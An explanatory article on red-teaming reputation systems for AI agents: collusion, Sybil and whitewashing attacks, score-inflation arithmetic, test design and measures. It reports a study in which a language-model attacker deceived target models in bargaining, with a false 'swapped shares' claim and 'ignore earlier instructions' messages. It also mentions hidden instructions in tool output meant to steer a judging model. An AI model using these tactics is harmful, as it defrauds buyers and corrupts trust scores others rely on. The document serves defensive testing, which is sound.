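# Red-teaming reputation systems for AI agents: tests for collusion and score inflation

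## What is a reputation system for AI agents, and how can it be manipulated?

A reputation system collects reports on how participants behaved in the past, combines them into a score, and lets others act on that score. Online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to use these systems, which gave strangers some idea of whom they were trading with. Reputation systems now also cover AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a large language model, that carry out tasks on their own, such as searching, writing code, or buying services from other programs. An agent can check another agent's score before hiring it, and a marketplace can use scores to decide which agents get work, access, or a vote.

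In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. Manipulation makes those predictions less accurate. Because a good score is worth money, some participants will try to get one without earning it, so red teams attack these systems to find weaknesses before a real adversary does.

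### Why agents need a reputation

AI agents already buy services from sellers they do not know. Between late March and late August 2026, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted about 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services without human involvement. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Anyone can list a service on such a market under any description. A human buyer might rely on a known brand, written reviews or the courts, but an agent spending a cent at a time cannot use any of these efficiently.

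The alternatives to a reputation system also have problems. A list of approved sellers needs reviewers, who cannot keep up with the number of services. A credential shows who operates a service but doesn't show how well it works. Paying a third party to check each purchase can cost at least a dollar, which makes little sense for a one-cent purchase.

Another argument for reputation systems is efficiency. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) points out that each agent currently has to discover for itself which tools have been abandoned and which data sources carry outdated numbers. The paper's platform, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and post a rating afterwards. In *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design for software-engineering marketplaces, reputation also determines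 which agent gets a task, how much data and tooling it may access, and how strictly someone checks its work.

All of these designs have the same five parts: an identity that the record is attached to, feedback about behaviour, an aggregation rule (the formula that turns individual ratings into one score), a published score, and a decision that depends on the score. An attacker can target any of them.

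### Identity

The identity is typically an account name or a cryptographic key. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) observes that identities are essentially free on an open network that requires only a key. This makes two attacks possible.

Sybil identities are many identities that one party controls and presents as independent. For example, the owner of a translation agent might register fifty more accounts and have each one praise the agent's translations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. That ratio does not prove an attack, since an owner may have honest reasons to run many agents, but it means the number of agents that agree is a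 poor guide to the number of independent opinions. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied the ERC-8004 registries, which record agents and their feedback on public blockchains, and found that removing feedback flagged as Sybil left many agents with no valid ratings.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. For example, an agent might take payment for ten reports, deliver none, and reappear the next morning with a new key and no complaints against it. Systems that record only complaints are especially vulnerable, because a newcomer looks the same as an agent with years of good service. The usual remedy is to distrust newcomers until they have built up a record, which also disadvantages honest ones.

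### Feedback

Feedback can be a rating that someone chooses to write or an event that software records automatically, such as a payment or a failed call. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list three strategic threats to reputation systems: dishonest or careless feedback, whitewashing and Sybil attacks.

In mutual endorsement, participants rate each other well whatever the quality of their work. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes an early case on eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales beforehand. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

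Requiring proof of a real transaction behind every rating stops people from reviewing transactions that never happened, but it doesn't stop collusion. Colluders can transact with each other for real, and as Hoffman and colleagues note, they can generate verifiable positive feedback faster than honest participants do. The people or programs that check the work can also collude. Chishti and colleagues warn that an agent and its verifier may agree on false approvals.

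Slander is the reverse, a false negative rating given to lower another agent's score. Suppose two agents sell weather data, and the owner of one has twenty accounts report that the other's data are useless. Making the system less sensitive to bad ratings would weaken this attack, but a truly bad agent would then take longer to lose its standing. If the slanderers otherwise behave well, their reports may look just like deserved criticism.

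Low-information activity is harder to spot because nobody has to lie. Good and bad agents perform it almost equally well, so an observer learns little from it about which kind an agent is. For example, reliable agents might complete a simple file conversion 99 times in 100 and unreliable ones 98 times. An unreliable agent can do thousands of these conversions and build a long, truthful record of success that is nearly worthless as evidence of reliability.

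Popularity can be just as uninformative. Chard and colleagues sampled the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook and had a language model grade the quality of three comments from each. The grades had almost no correlation (r = 0.02) with karma, the site's points score. Median karma was 117 among low-graded agents and 116 among high-graded ones. The quality grades are a model's opinion, though a second model that regraded 3,306 of the comments largely agreed (r = 0.85). The sample also included only very active accounts, so karma might still distinguish them from less active ones.

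### The aggregation rule

The crudest reputation rules only count events, such as payments. If a marketplace ranks sellers by the number of payments they receive, a seller can set up its own buyers and pay itself, losing only the network fee. Ramji and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating a median reputation in active marketplaces costs $0.0027.

Many more careful systems descend from the Beta rule of Jøsang and Ismail. It treats an agent's future behaviour as an unknown probability of success and updates an estimate of that probability as reports come in. The estimate starts from a prior equivalent to one success and one failure. After r successes and s failures, the score is the mean of the resulting probability distribution, known as a Beta distribution:

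score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no reports, the score is 1/2. With seven successes and one failure, it is 8/10, or 0.8. The unreliable file converter above, with 98 successes in 100 attempts, would score 99/102, or 0.97. The basic formula does not account for task difficulty, although the 2002 paper suggests giving more weight to feedback from expensive transactions so that negligible ones cannot dominate.

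Reports from several raters are combined by adding up their successes and failures. This assumes that the reports are independent, as Jøsang and Ismail state. Sybil identities violate that assumption because one owner controls them all. If fifty such accounts each report a single success, a new agent's score rises to 51/52, or 0.98.

Cairn uses a version of this rule with two additions, time decay and shrinkage. For each agent (or tool, or data source) it keeps two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. When a new rating arrives, the evidence above those starting values first decays, with a half-life of three days. The rating then consists of a grade g between 0 and 1 and a weight w, where 1 means that the rater used the thing directly and 0.5 that it only inspected it. The update is:

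α increases by w × g, and β increases by w × (1 − g)

The mean is α / (α + β), as before. Cairn then calculates how much evidence stands behind the mean. If n is the total evidence above the starting values, that is (α − 1) + (β − 1), then:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

score = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

The last line applies shrinkage, which keeps the score closer to 0.5 when there is less evidence. If a new agent receives one fully negative rating from a direct user, α is 1 and β is 2, so the mean is 1/3. One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 1/4. The score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.458, so one hostile rater has lowered it from 0.5 by about 0.04. If nobody else rates the agent, half of that evidence is gone after three days and the score rises to about 0.486.

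A single rating has little effect, whether honest or not, but many ratings together can have a large one, and the formula doesn't account for who submitted them. Ten perfect ratings in quick succession give a new agent a mean of 11/12, a confidence of 10/13, and a score of 0.82, whether they come from ten satisfied customers or from ten accounts with one owner. Cairn requires a registered key for posting ratings, so its protection depends partly on how hard those keys are to get. In Chard and colleagues' own simulations, ratings stayed reliable only while most raters were honest.

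An older approach weights each rating by the rater's own reputation. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes such a system for file-sharing networks. Each participant divides a fixed total of trust among those who served it well, so nobody gains influence by giving enormous ratings. A participant's score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each contribution multiplied by the giver's score. This definition is circular, but repeating the calculation makes the scores settle (on an eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, hence the name). To keep a closed ring of colluders from trapping trust among themselves, each round also sends a fixed share to a few participants whom the designers trust from the start. A ring of new accounts that no outsider rates well therefore ends up with a score of zero. In the paper's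 simulations, the method still reduced the number of bad downloads with up to 70% of participants in a malicious collective. However, it depends heavily on choosing the trusted few well, and a colluder who serves outsiders honestly can earn real trust and pass it on to the rest of the group.

### The published score and the decision

A correctly calculated score is of little use if it changes before it reaches the reader. EigenTrust does not let participants compute their own scores, because they could falsify them. Several other participants compute each score, and a majority vote settles any differences. An attacker can also try to overload the service so that nobody can look up a bad record in time. Scores can also be out of date without any attack. A program's saved copy of a Cairn score does not decay until the next rating arrives, so Chard and colleagues advise reading the score again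 before acting on it.

Reputation systems can also be manipulated when they reduce an agent's varied history to a single score. Chishti and colleagues imagine two agents. One has completed 500 debugging tasks, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. The other has done much less debugging but has completed 30 security audits, 85% of them successfully according to expert reviewers. If a client with $10 million at stake needs a security audit, a single score would probably favour the first agent, even though its debugging record is weak evidence that it can do the audit. An agent that understands this can build up its score on tasks unrelated to the jobs it wants. The researchers propose keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to stricter checks.

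An attacker benefits from manipulating a score when it changes how others decide to treat an agent. That decision often depends on a trust threshold, a score above which others treat an agent as trustworthy, so the attacker needs a score only slightly above it. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for blockchain infrastructure on which agents trade, describes an attack in which several agents under one owner exchange artificial requests and replies, timed to resemble normal traffic, until one of them passes the minimum score that outside customers require. Cairn also has a threshold. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3, and it takes two fresh ratings to reach that level.

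Attackers can also earn a good score honestly and exploit it later, as the painting sellers meant to do. In an oscillation attack, a group splits into teams. One team behaves well and vouches for the other, which cheats until its reputation runs out, and then they swap roles. Hoffman and colleagues considered a perfect defence against such coordinated attacks an open problem.

### What changes when the participants are software

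These attacks are not new. The main difference is that AI agents make them easier to carry out. The eBay sellers needed accomplices, time, and some honest sales, whereas the owner of an agent can start another copy in moments, without accomplices who might quarrel over the proceeds.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways software agents can coordinate more easily than people. They can exchange information at very high bandwidth, and they may be instances of a single underlying model, which reduces conflict within the group. The paper discusses these properties in the context of useful collaboration, but they would also help colluders. A shared model can distort reputation scores even when nobody colludes. If a hundred agents run on the same model and that model tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, their ratings may all repeat the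 same mistake. Checking that the agents have different owners would not reveal this.

Cairn can attach to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a small language model observes each tool call and writes a rating at negligible cost. This is a sensible response to the shortage of feedback. Ramji and colleagues put the total number of voluntary ratings recorded on blockchains at under 4,000. But automatic rating also opens a new route for attack, because a tool's output can contain hidden instructions meant to steer the judging model. Under Cairn's guidelines, the judge should give such attempts a zero. Attackers can also automate their own ratings. Cairn's three-day half-life means that a false reputation needs constant upkeep, which would wear out a human attacker. A script, however, can submit ratings every hour with hardly more work than every day. By Cairn's formula, one perfect rating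 a day holds a score at about 0.72, and one an hour holds it at about 0.98.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for reputation systems that resist Sybil attacks and cannot be manipulated. They envision a future economy where reputation would govern access and agents' combined abilities might exceed those of any single system. Their proposal addresses several of the weak points above. Each agent would carry a cryptographic identity bound to its owner's verified legal identity, which would make Sybil identities and whitewashing harder. Agents would put down a deposit before high-stakes work and lose it if they misbehaved, and monitors would search the transaction record for circular payments among supposedly independent agents. They also call for continuous red-teaming of the market as a whole.

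## How is a red-team exercise on a reputation system designed and scored?

Red teams test reputation systems in two main ways. In a collusion test, several agents coordinate their ratings or actions to move scores away from what their behaviour merits. In an inflation test, an agent tries to raise its score without becoming more capable or more reliable. For both tests, testers have to decide what the attacker wants, what resources it can use and what kind of population surrounds it, and choose measures that would reveal a failure.

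### Early tests

Researchers tested reputation systems long before agents ran on language models. In the 2000s, some built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulation in which competing programs appraised paintings for clients. Each program could ask others for their opinions and had to decide which to trust. According to *A Specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, the designers wanted both a competition with objective measures and a toolkit for repeatable experiments.

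Kerr (2008) objected in a seminar talk, *Smart cheaters do prosper*, that researchers often tested reputation systems against simple agents that cheat at random, and seldom asked whether a motivated attacker could defeat them. If a seller cheats at random in one sale out of five, a formula that averages past outcomes will settle near 0.8, which describes that seller fairly. A cleverer seller completes fifty trivial sales honestly and then cheats on an expensive one while its average is still perfect.

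Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, attacked published trust models for electronic marketplaces, where agents buy from and sell to one another. In a second paper, *An Experimental Testbed for Evaluation of Trust and Reputation Systems* (2009), they reported that a number of noteworthy systems "could be readily defeated", which exposed the limits of the systems' original evaluations. They considered ART a successful competition but less suited to examining one system at a time, so they proposed their own testbed, built on the one they had used for the attacks.

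### The attacker's goal and budget

Testers should write down a success condition before the attack starts. "Manipulate the scores" is too vague, because they could afterwards pick whichever number moved and call that success. Ramji and colleagues, whose Anduin system ranks sellers by their payment history, counted an attack as successful if a seller owned by the attacker reached position k or better in a buyer's list of recommendations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses a trust threshold instead, and examines what it takes to raise an agent's average rating to 90 out of 100.

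The choice of what counts as a successful attack can change whether a system is judged safe. Ramji and colleagues priced an attack on a simple ranking by number of customers and found that reaching first place cost about 700 times as much as reaching the top 25. A tester who considered only first place would have judged that ranking safe.

The test has to specify how many identities and how much money, time and knowledge the attacker has. Identities are the easiest to count. *ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reputation system for companies in supply chains, not AI agents, but its tests also apply well to agents. In one, a single attacker controls one, three, five or ten registered identities. Ramji and colleagues put no limit on identities and count money instead. They charge the attacker only the network fee for a payment between its own accounts, but the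 full amount plus the fee for a payment to an outsider. With a fee of 1.7 cents, a fake $5 sale between the attacker's own accounts costs 1.7 cents, and a real $5 purchase from an honest seller costs $5.017. The attack cost is the smallest total that meets the success condition.

One version of Anduin counts the number of different days on which a buyer paid a seller, so faking thirty days of purchases takes thirty days. This version predicted buyers' choices best, but Ramji and colleagues left it out of their main cost comparison because they could not express waiting in dollars. Testers could avoid this problem by reporting dollars and days separately.

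An attacker who knows the scoring formula can calculate which attack takes the fewest resources, while one who doesn't has to experiment. Many blockchain systems run their formula as public code, so it makes sense to give it to the attacker when testing them. If a system resists attack only while its formula is secret, testers should report that as a weakness.

A budget also needs to list what the attacker cannot do. Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the sellers that a buyer already uses. This is reasonable for most buyers, but a patient attacker could run an honest service for a while and become one of those sellers. The attack costs in their paper do not cover that case.

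### The honest population

An attacker's ratings mix with everyone else's, so the result depends on how the honest participants behave. The collusion test by Iftekhar and colleagues has 100 participants, 10 of whom collude, and runs 2,000 interactions over 60 simulated days. Each interaction has a 30% chance of being collusive. Honest interactions succeed 88% of the time and collusive ones 98% of the time. These settings largely decide how a naive system will perform, because a rule that only averages outcomes will tend to rank the colluders higher when their interactions look more successful.

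Testers can avoid inventing a population by inserting a simulated attacker into real records. Ramji and colleagues did this with 90 days of payments from x402, the payment protocol for software agents, so the buyers' habits were real. To check their rankings, however, the researchers needed buyers who went on to pay an established seller that was new to them within the next 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers did, so the test was limited to them. Buyers who come back and try new sellers may well differ from the rest.

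### Comparison runs, seeds and a stopping rule

Scores change even when nobody attacks, so testers need a baseline run in which the would-be attackers behave honestly and everything else stays the same. The difference in scores between the baseline and the attack run measures the attack's effect. This is easy to do in a simulation, but events on a live platform can't be rerun without the attacker. The closest substitute is to remove suspicious ratings and recalculate the scores, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* does. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the suspicious ratings are identified.

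A defence can also look better than it is because of luck in a single run. A simulator draws random numbers to decide who meets whom and which deals succeed. A seed is the number that fixes those draws, so the same seed always produces the same history. Iftekhar and colleagues used 30 seeds for each condition and replayed the same 30 histories under every scoring rule, so no rule could benefit from an easier history.

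This pairing makes small effects detectable. When the researchers removed one part of their defence, the colluders' average gain grew by 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.038. Two unpaired sets of 30 runs with the same spread would have given an interval roughly nine times as wide. A narrow interval only rules out luck within the simulator, so the result could still be misleading if the simulator's assumptions about how people or agents behave are unrealistic.

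Finally, testers need to decide when the attack ends, because almost any system will eventually fail if they keep trying until something works, and almost any will pass if they give up at the first setback. The collusion test in *ReputationChain* ends after its 2,000 interactions. A cost calculation like Ramji and colleagues' ends when it finds the cheapest successful attack. For an attacker that learns by trial and error, the stopping rule has to limit the number of attempts. On a live platform, it should also cover harm. For example, testers might agree to withdraw an inflated agent as soon as a real customer tries to hire it.

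### Where to run the test

Testers can attack the formula on paper, a simulation with scripted agents that follow fixed rules, a simulation with language-model agents, or the live platform. Each target is more realistic than the last, but tends to cost more to test and give testers less control.

| Setting | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the formula | Very low: algebra, sometimes with a copy of real scores | Low: leaves out how participants react | Complete |
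| Scripted simulation | Low: thousands of interactions on an ordinary computer | Only as good as the assumed behaviour | High: the same seed repeats a run exactly |
| Language-model agents | Higher: every message requires a paid model call | Better: agents can persuade, misread and improvise | Partial: answers vary between runs |
| Live platform | Highest: real fees, staff time and possible harm | Highest | Low: other participants act at the same time |

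A red-team exercise should start by analyzing the reputation formula, because analysis can prove that an attack works indefinitely, while a simulation can only show that it works until the simulation ends. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) studied cheaters that alternate between cooperating and cheating. They proved that such a cheater can always choose a cycle length that lets it exploit four published types of trust model indefinitely. Against a fifth model, AER, no single cycle length works forever.

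The algebra can miss failures outside the formula, such as a language model accepting a false excuse for a failed job. Tests with language-model agents can reveal these failures, and live tests can reveal others, but live-test results go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents from many providers, all with changed strategies. The report recommends updating such tests regularly.

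### Measuring how far scores moved

Iftekhar and colleagues define four measures that would suit most reputation systems. Collusive gain measures how far the colluders' average score rises during the test:

collusive gain = colluders' mean score at the end − colluders' mean score at the start

The false trust elevation rate is the share of malicious participants that end up with a high-trust score:

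false trust elevation rate = malicious participants with high trust / all malicious participants

The reputation inflation ratio compares attackers with honest participants:

reputation inflation ratio = attackers' mean score / honest participants' mean score

A ratio above 1 means that the attackers look better than honest participants on average. The false low-trust rate measures the damage that a strict system does to honest newcomers:

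false low-trust rate = honest newcomers below the trust threshold / all honest newcomers

Suppose four colluders start at 0.50 and end at 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. Honest participants average 0.80, and the trust threshold is 0.65. The colluders' final mean is 0.70, so the collusive gain is 0.20 and the inflation ratio is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. Three of the four end above the threshold, so the false trust elevation rate is 75%. If 3 of 20 honest newcomers end below 0.65, the false low-trust rate is 15%.

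The example shows that one measure is not enough. The inflation ratio is below 1, but a customer who trusts anyone scoring above 0.65 would still hire three of the four colluders. Similarly, the full defence in *ReputationChain* cut the average collusive gain by more than half, but 73% of colluders still passed the threshold.

Collusive gain has a weakness of its own, because it compares the end of a run with its start and not with a run without collusion. Under plain averaging, the colluders in *ReputationChain* rose from 0.50 to about 0.87, a gain of 0.37. But honest participants also start at 0.50 and rise as they complete deals. In this simulation an outcome counts in proportion to the deal's risk, which averages 0.8, so a participant with an 88% success rate should reach about

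0.5 + 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.5) = 0.80

That is a gain of 0.30 without collusion, so an ordinary participant would have earned most of the gain measured for the colluders under plain averaging. The measure overstates what collusion achieved, but it is still useful for comparing defences on the same histories.

The false low-trust rate needs similar care. Iftekhar and colleagues measured it in a separate simulation of 60 honest participants, 20 of them newcomers, with no attackers. That simulation compares two ways of letting old scores fade, and doesn't show how many newcomers the measures against collusion would harm. A fuller exercise would calculate all four numbers from the same runs.

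Testers should also check that the scores remain useful. Ramji and colleagues point out that a system that gives everyone the same score is impossible to manipulate but gives buyers no information, so they report accuracy together with attack cost. To measure accuracy, they take the new seller that a buyer paid next and calculate how often the system had ranked it above another candidate chosen at random. A random ranking would do this half the time. When sellers were ranked by number of customers, pushing one to first place was very expensive, but only 3.7% of buyers next paid the seller ranked first. This accuracy figure measures how well a system predicts buyers' choices, which is not quite the same as seller quality, because a buyer may choose a bad seller.

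### How many ratings does it take to cross a threshold?

For systems that publish a plain average, a short calculation gives the size of the attack. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m on a 100-point scale, and the attacker wants to lift that average to a threshold T. The attacker adds k ratings of 100. The new average is

(n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k)

Setting this equal to T and solving for k gives

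k = n(T − m) / (100 − T)

rounded up to a whole number. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses this formula for the ERC-8004 registries.

For example, an agent might have an average of 80 and a threshold of 90. If it has one rating, k = 1 × 10/10 = 1, and one perfect rating raises the average to (80 + 100)/2 = 90. If it has nine ratings, k = 9 × 10/10 = 9, and nine perfect ratings raise the average to (720 + 900)/18 = 90. If the system accepts one rating per account, the attacker needs k fake accounts.

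The number of extra perfect ratings needed, k, grows only in proportion to n, so a longer honest record makes the attack harder but not impossible. For an agent with nine ratings, raising the threshold to 95 triples k from 9 to 27. But many agents have so few ratings that neither factor protects against the attack. When the researchers applied the formula to real ratings on three blockchains, the median agent on each needed one extra perfect rating to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

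The formula depends on a cap of 100 for each rating. ERC-8004 sets no such cap, and without one, a single rating of (n + 1)T − nm is enough to raise the average to T. For the agent with nine ratings, this is 900 − 720 = 180, so one rating of 180 raises the average as much as nine ratings of 100.

The same algebra applies to slander. To pull an average of m down to T with ratings of zero, an attacker needs n(m − T)/T of them, rounded up. An agent with nine ratings and an average of 95 falls to 85.5 after a single zero. Near the top of the scale, pushing an agent below a threshold is therefore much easier than lifting one above it, and an exercise that tests only inflation will miss this.

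These calculations assume that the system weights every rating equally and that no honest ratings arrive during the attack. They do not apply to systems that use a median, discount repeated ratings from the same account, or weight raters by their own reputation. Testers of such systems need a new formula or a simulation.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker follows the same plan whatever happens. All the colluders in *ReputationChain* are fixed, and they keep dealing with each other even when the system discounts repeated dealings. An adaptive attacker changes its strategy in response to the defence, so it might avoid the discount by recruiting more partners and dealing with each less often. A defence that works well against fixed attackers could do much worse against adaptive ones, which Iftekhar and colleagues list as future work.

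One way to build an adaptive attacker is to reward it only for profit. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, call this profit-driven red teaming. The testers do not write a list of attacks, and no judge decides whether a message counts as deceptive. The attacker is a language model whose prompt describes its strategy. A search program writes variants of the prompt, plays each one against the target, keeps those with the highest average profit, and repeats the process with them. In the experiments, it wrote three variants of each surviving prompt, kept the best four, and stopped after five rounds.

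Wang and colleagues tried the method on four economic games, none of which involves a reputation score. In one game, two players bargain over 100 units and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 units of profit to share. A player that refuses every offer breaks even. The attacker was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the targets were six language models, including GPT-5.2 itself. The researchers compared the original attacker with the optimised one by running 20 games with each against every target.

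The original attacker averaged between 20 and 22 units, roughly an even split. After the search, it averaged between 39 and 65, and more than 40 against five of the six targets, so these targets were typically accepting deals at a loss when they could have refused. One of its tricks was to offer the target 5 units out of 100 and claim that the display had swapped the two shares. The researchers stress that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics and not on prompt injection (instructions hidden in its messages to override the target's own). However, several of the messages they print tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, so the distinction seems less clear than they suggest.

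The experiments also show how testing against a fixed attacker can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues had each target summarise its worst games into a short list of warnings and added the list to its prompt. One target, GPT-OSS-120B, went from an average loss of 25 units to an average profit of 7, but it was playing the same attacker it had faced when it wrote the warnings. A stricter test would repeat the search after each change to the defence. The researchers mention preliminary results from such tests, in which most of the improved targets held up and a minority needed further rounds of training.

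To apply the method to a reputation system, testers could define profit as the income from jobs the attacker wins, minus everything it spends on identities, fees and fake transactions. The attacker could then combine collusion, slander and whitewashing in ways the testers had not thought of. It might also discover that honest work pays best, which would be an encouraging result for the system. In the bargaining game, some of the strategies the search tried were ordinary offers of an even split, so testers would have to check where the profit came from before counting it as a successful attack.

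Profit is not always the right reward. A competitor may pay to ruin a rival's score without earning anything directly, and an owner of many agents may want votes rather than money. The method also needs an outcome that a program can calculate reliably, which is easy in a bargaining game but harder in a marketplace, where the benefits of a good reputation may take months to arrive.

### Is there a common standard?

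There appears to be no common standard for testing agent reputation systems for collusion or score inflation. ART came closest because it offered a shared platform with agreed measures, but it predates language-model agents and tested programs in only one invented trade. The 2026 studies each define success differently. Ramji and colleagues measure the cost of a place in a ranking, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counts the ratings needed to cross a threshold, and Iftekhar and colleagues measure changes in average scores. Nobody can convert one of these results into another without rerunning the tests.

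*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, treats shared testing as an open problem. When agents from several organisations interact, no organisation can test the whole system alone, because none can inspect or copy all the agents. An organisation can build stand-ins for the missing agents, perhaps from copies of its own, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents work. The institute recommends a shared test environment where every participant enters its own agents and sees the results, and notes that several groups have begun developing one.

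A standard would also need to state what a system must achieve to pass. The institute proposes requiring reputation systems in open agent markets to resist Sybil identities and to correct for the tendency of language models to pass on praise more readily than criticism. At the time of its report, it found no deployed system that met either requirement.

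## How are colluding raters simulated, and when do they win?

Collusion tests usually start with scripted agents, which Chard and colleagues used to test their rating platform, Cairn. In their simulation, the defence held until colluders were no longer a minority, then collapsed. Simple arithmetic explains this result if agents choose partners at random and colluders serve everyone else badly. Attackers can avoid both conditions, and a much smaller group can then win.

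### Cairn's simulation

In each interaction, an agent picks a peer, gives it a task and receives a right or wrong answer. It then submits a rating, which may or may not match what happened. An honest rater gives 1.0 for a right answer and 0.0 for a wrong one. The simulation has six kinds of agent:

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
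| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0.0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1.0 for its own group, 0.0 for outsiders |
| Camouflage | Correct up to a set number of answers, then wrong | Truthful |

Separating how an agent answers from how it rates others lets testers see whether a failure comes from wrong answers or false ratings. The persistent liar, for example, gives wrong answers but rates its peers truthfully.

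After each rating, Cairn updates the score with its version of the Beta rule, in which older evidence counts for less. Chard and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and averaged the results. They first checked that the scores were accurate for honest and faulty agents, which all rate truthfully. Faulty agents' final scores differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average, so an agent that answers correctly 70% of the time would typically score between about 0.68 and 0.72.

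The paper does not give the number of agents or rounds, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The simulation used a shrinkage constant of 5 instead of the default of 3, so it pulled scores based on little evidence more strongly towards 0.5. With 20 units of evidence, confidence is 20/25, or 0.80, in the simulation and 20/23, or 0.87, under the default. Shrinkage moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so the larger constant should not change which agents score above 0.5, but it does affect rules that depend on confidence.

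### Why a majority matters

Suppose that a share q of the agents collude and that every agent picks its partners at random. A colluder receives a rating of 1 from other colluders, who make up a share q of its raters. It receives 0 from honest agents, because it gave them wrong answers. With many ratings, its average tends to

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

An honest agent receives 1 from other honest agents and 0 from colluders, so its average tends to

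(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

If 30% of agents collude, colluders average 0.3 and honest agents 0.7. At 50%, the two groups tie. At 60%, colluders average 0.6 and honest agents 0.4, so colluders now rank higher.

The simulation results fit this calculation. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn detected the colluders as long as they were a minority, but detection collapsed beyond that point. The collapse is sudden, even though the average scores change gradually, because detection is a yes-or-no decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, a colluder's expected score is below the cut-off at q = 0.45 and above it at q = 0.55.

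The change is slightly gradual because a colluder can receive mostly good ratings by chance even when colluders are a minority. If 40% of agents collude and each agent has 20 ratings, a colluder has about a 13% chance of receiving more than ten good ones. With 100 ratings, its chance of receiving more than 50 good ones is below 2%. Collecting more ratings therefore favors whichever side has the majority, including the colluders.

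The figure of one half also appears in research on paying people for honest feedback. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) found that if less than half the population can collude, a designer can sometimes set payments so that honest reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

Colluders who outnumber honest agents can still lose if they are split into rival groups. *Reputation Aggregation in Peer-to-Peer Network Using Differential Gossip Algorithm* (Gupta and Singh, 2012) analyses colluders in separate groups, who each report 1 for members of their own group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a network of 100 agents has 60 colluders in three groups of 20. By the paper's formula, each colluder gets 20 good reports from its group, and each honest agent gets 40 from the honest agents. The honest agents rank higher, but they score only 0.4, so a trust threshold of 0.5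 would reject them along with the colluders.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated a shared knowledge base in which 100 agents vote on what to include. In the harsher of two scenarios, only 25% of the agents were honest and 20% were malicious. Others were lazy, broken or inclined to agree with whoever had the highest reputation, so the dishonest agents were not one coalition. In this scenario, 80.7% of the entries accepted under the paper's reputation-weighted protocol were good, compared with 74.0% under a simple majority vote.

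Johnson also argues that honest agents should end up with better reputations than malicious ones. The protocol rewards agents that vote with the winning side, so honest agents gain influence if honest votes usually win. But this assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight, and Johnson acknowledges that the argument is circular. If malicious agents start with enough influence, the protocol could strengthen them instead.

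### How a minority can win

Cairn's colluders are easy to catch because they give every outsider a wrong answer. A more careful group would serve outsiders fairly well and cheat only in its ratings. For example, honest agents might succeed 90% of the time with everyone, while colluders succeed 80% of the time with outsiders. If the colluders still rate each other 1 and everyone else 0, the averages become:

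colluder's average = q + 0.8 × (1 − q)

honest agent's average = 0.9 × (1 − q)

The colluders win when q is greater than 0.1 × (1 − q), or when q exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). More generally, if d is the difference between the success rates that outsiders get from honest agents and from colluders, the colluders win when q exceeds d / (1 + d). Cairn's simulation has d = 1, the largest possible difference, so its threshold of one half is the most favourable case for the defender. In the careful version, the colluders have to do real work, but the group can be far smaller.

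A minority can also win by choosing whom to rate. Suppose there are 100 agents, ten of them colluders, and each agent submits 11 ratings. The colluders again serve all outsiders badly. If everyone picks partners at random, a colluder receives on average one good rating from its group and ten bad ones from honest agents. The table shows what happens if the colluders concentrate the same number of ratings while honest agents still choose at random.

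| How the colluders use their ratings | Good ratings received | Bad ratings received | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On random partners | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Only on each other, shared equally | 11 | 10 | 0.52 |
| Nine colluders rate only the tenth | 99 | 10 | 0.91 (for the tenth) |

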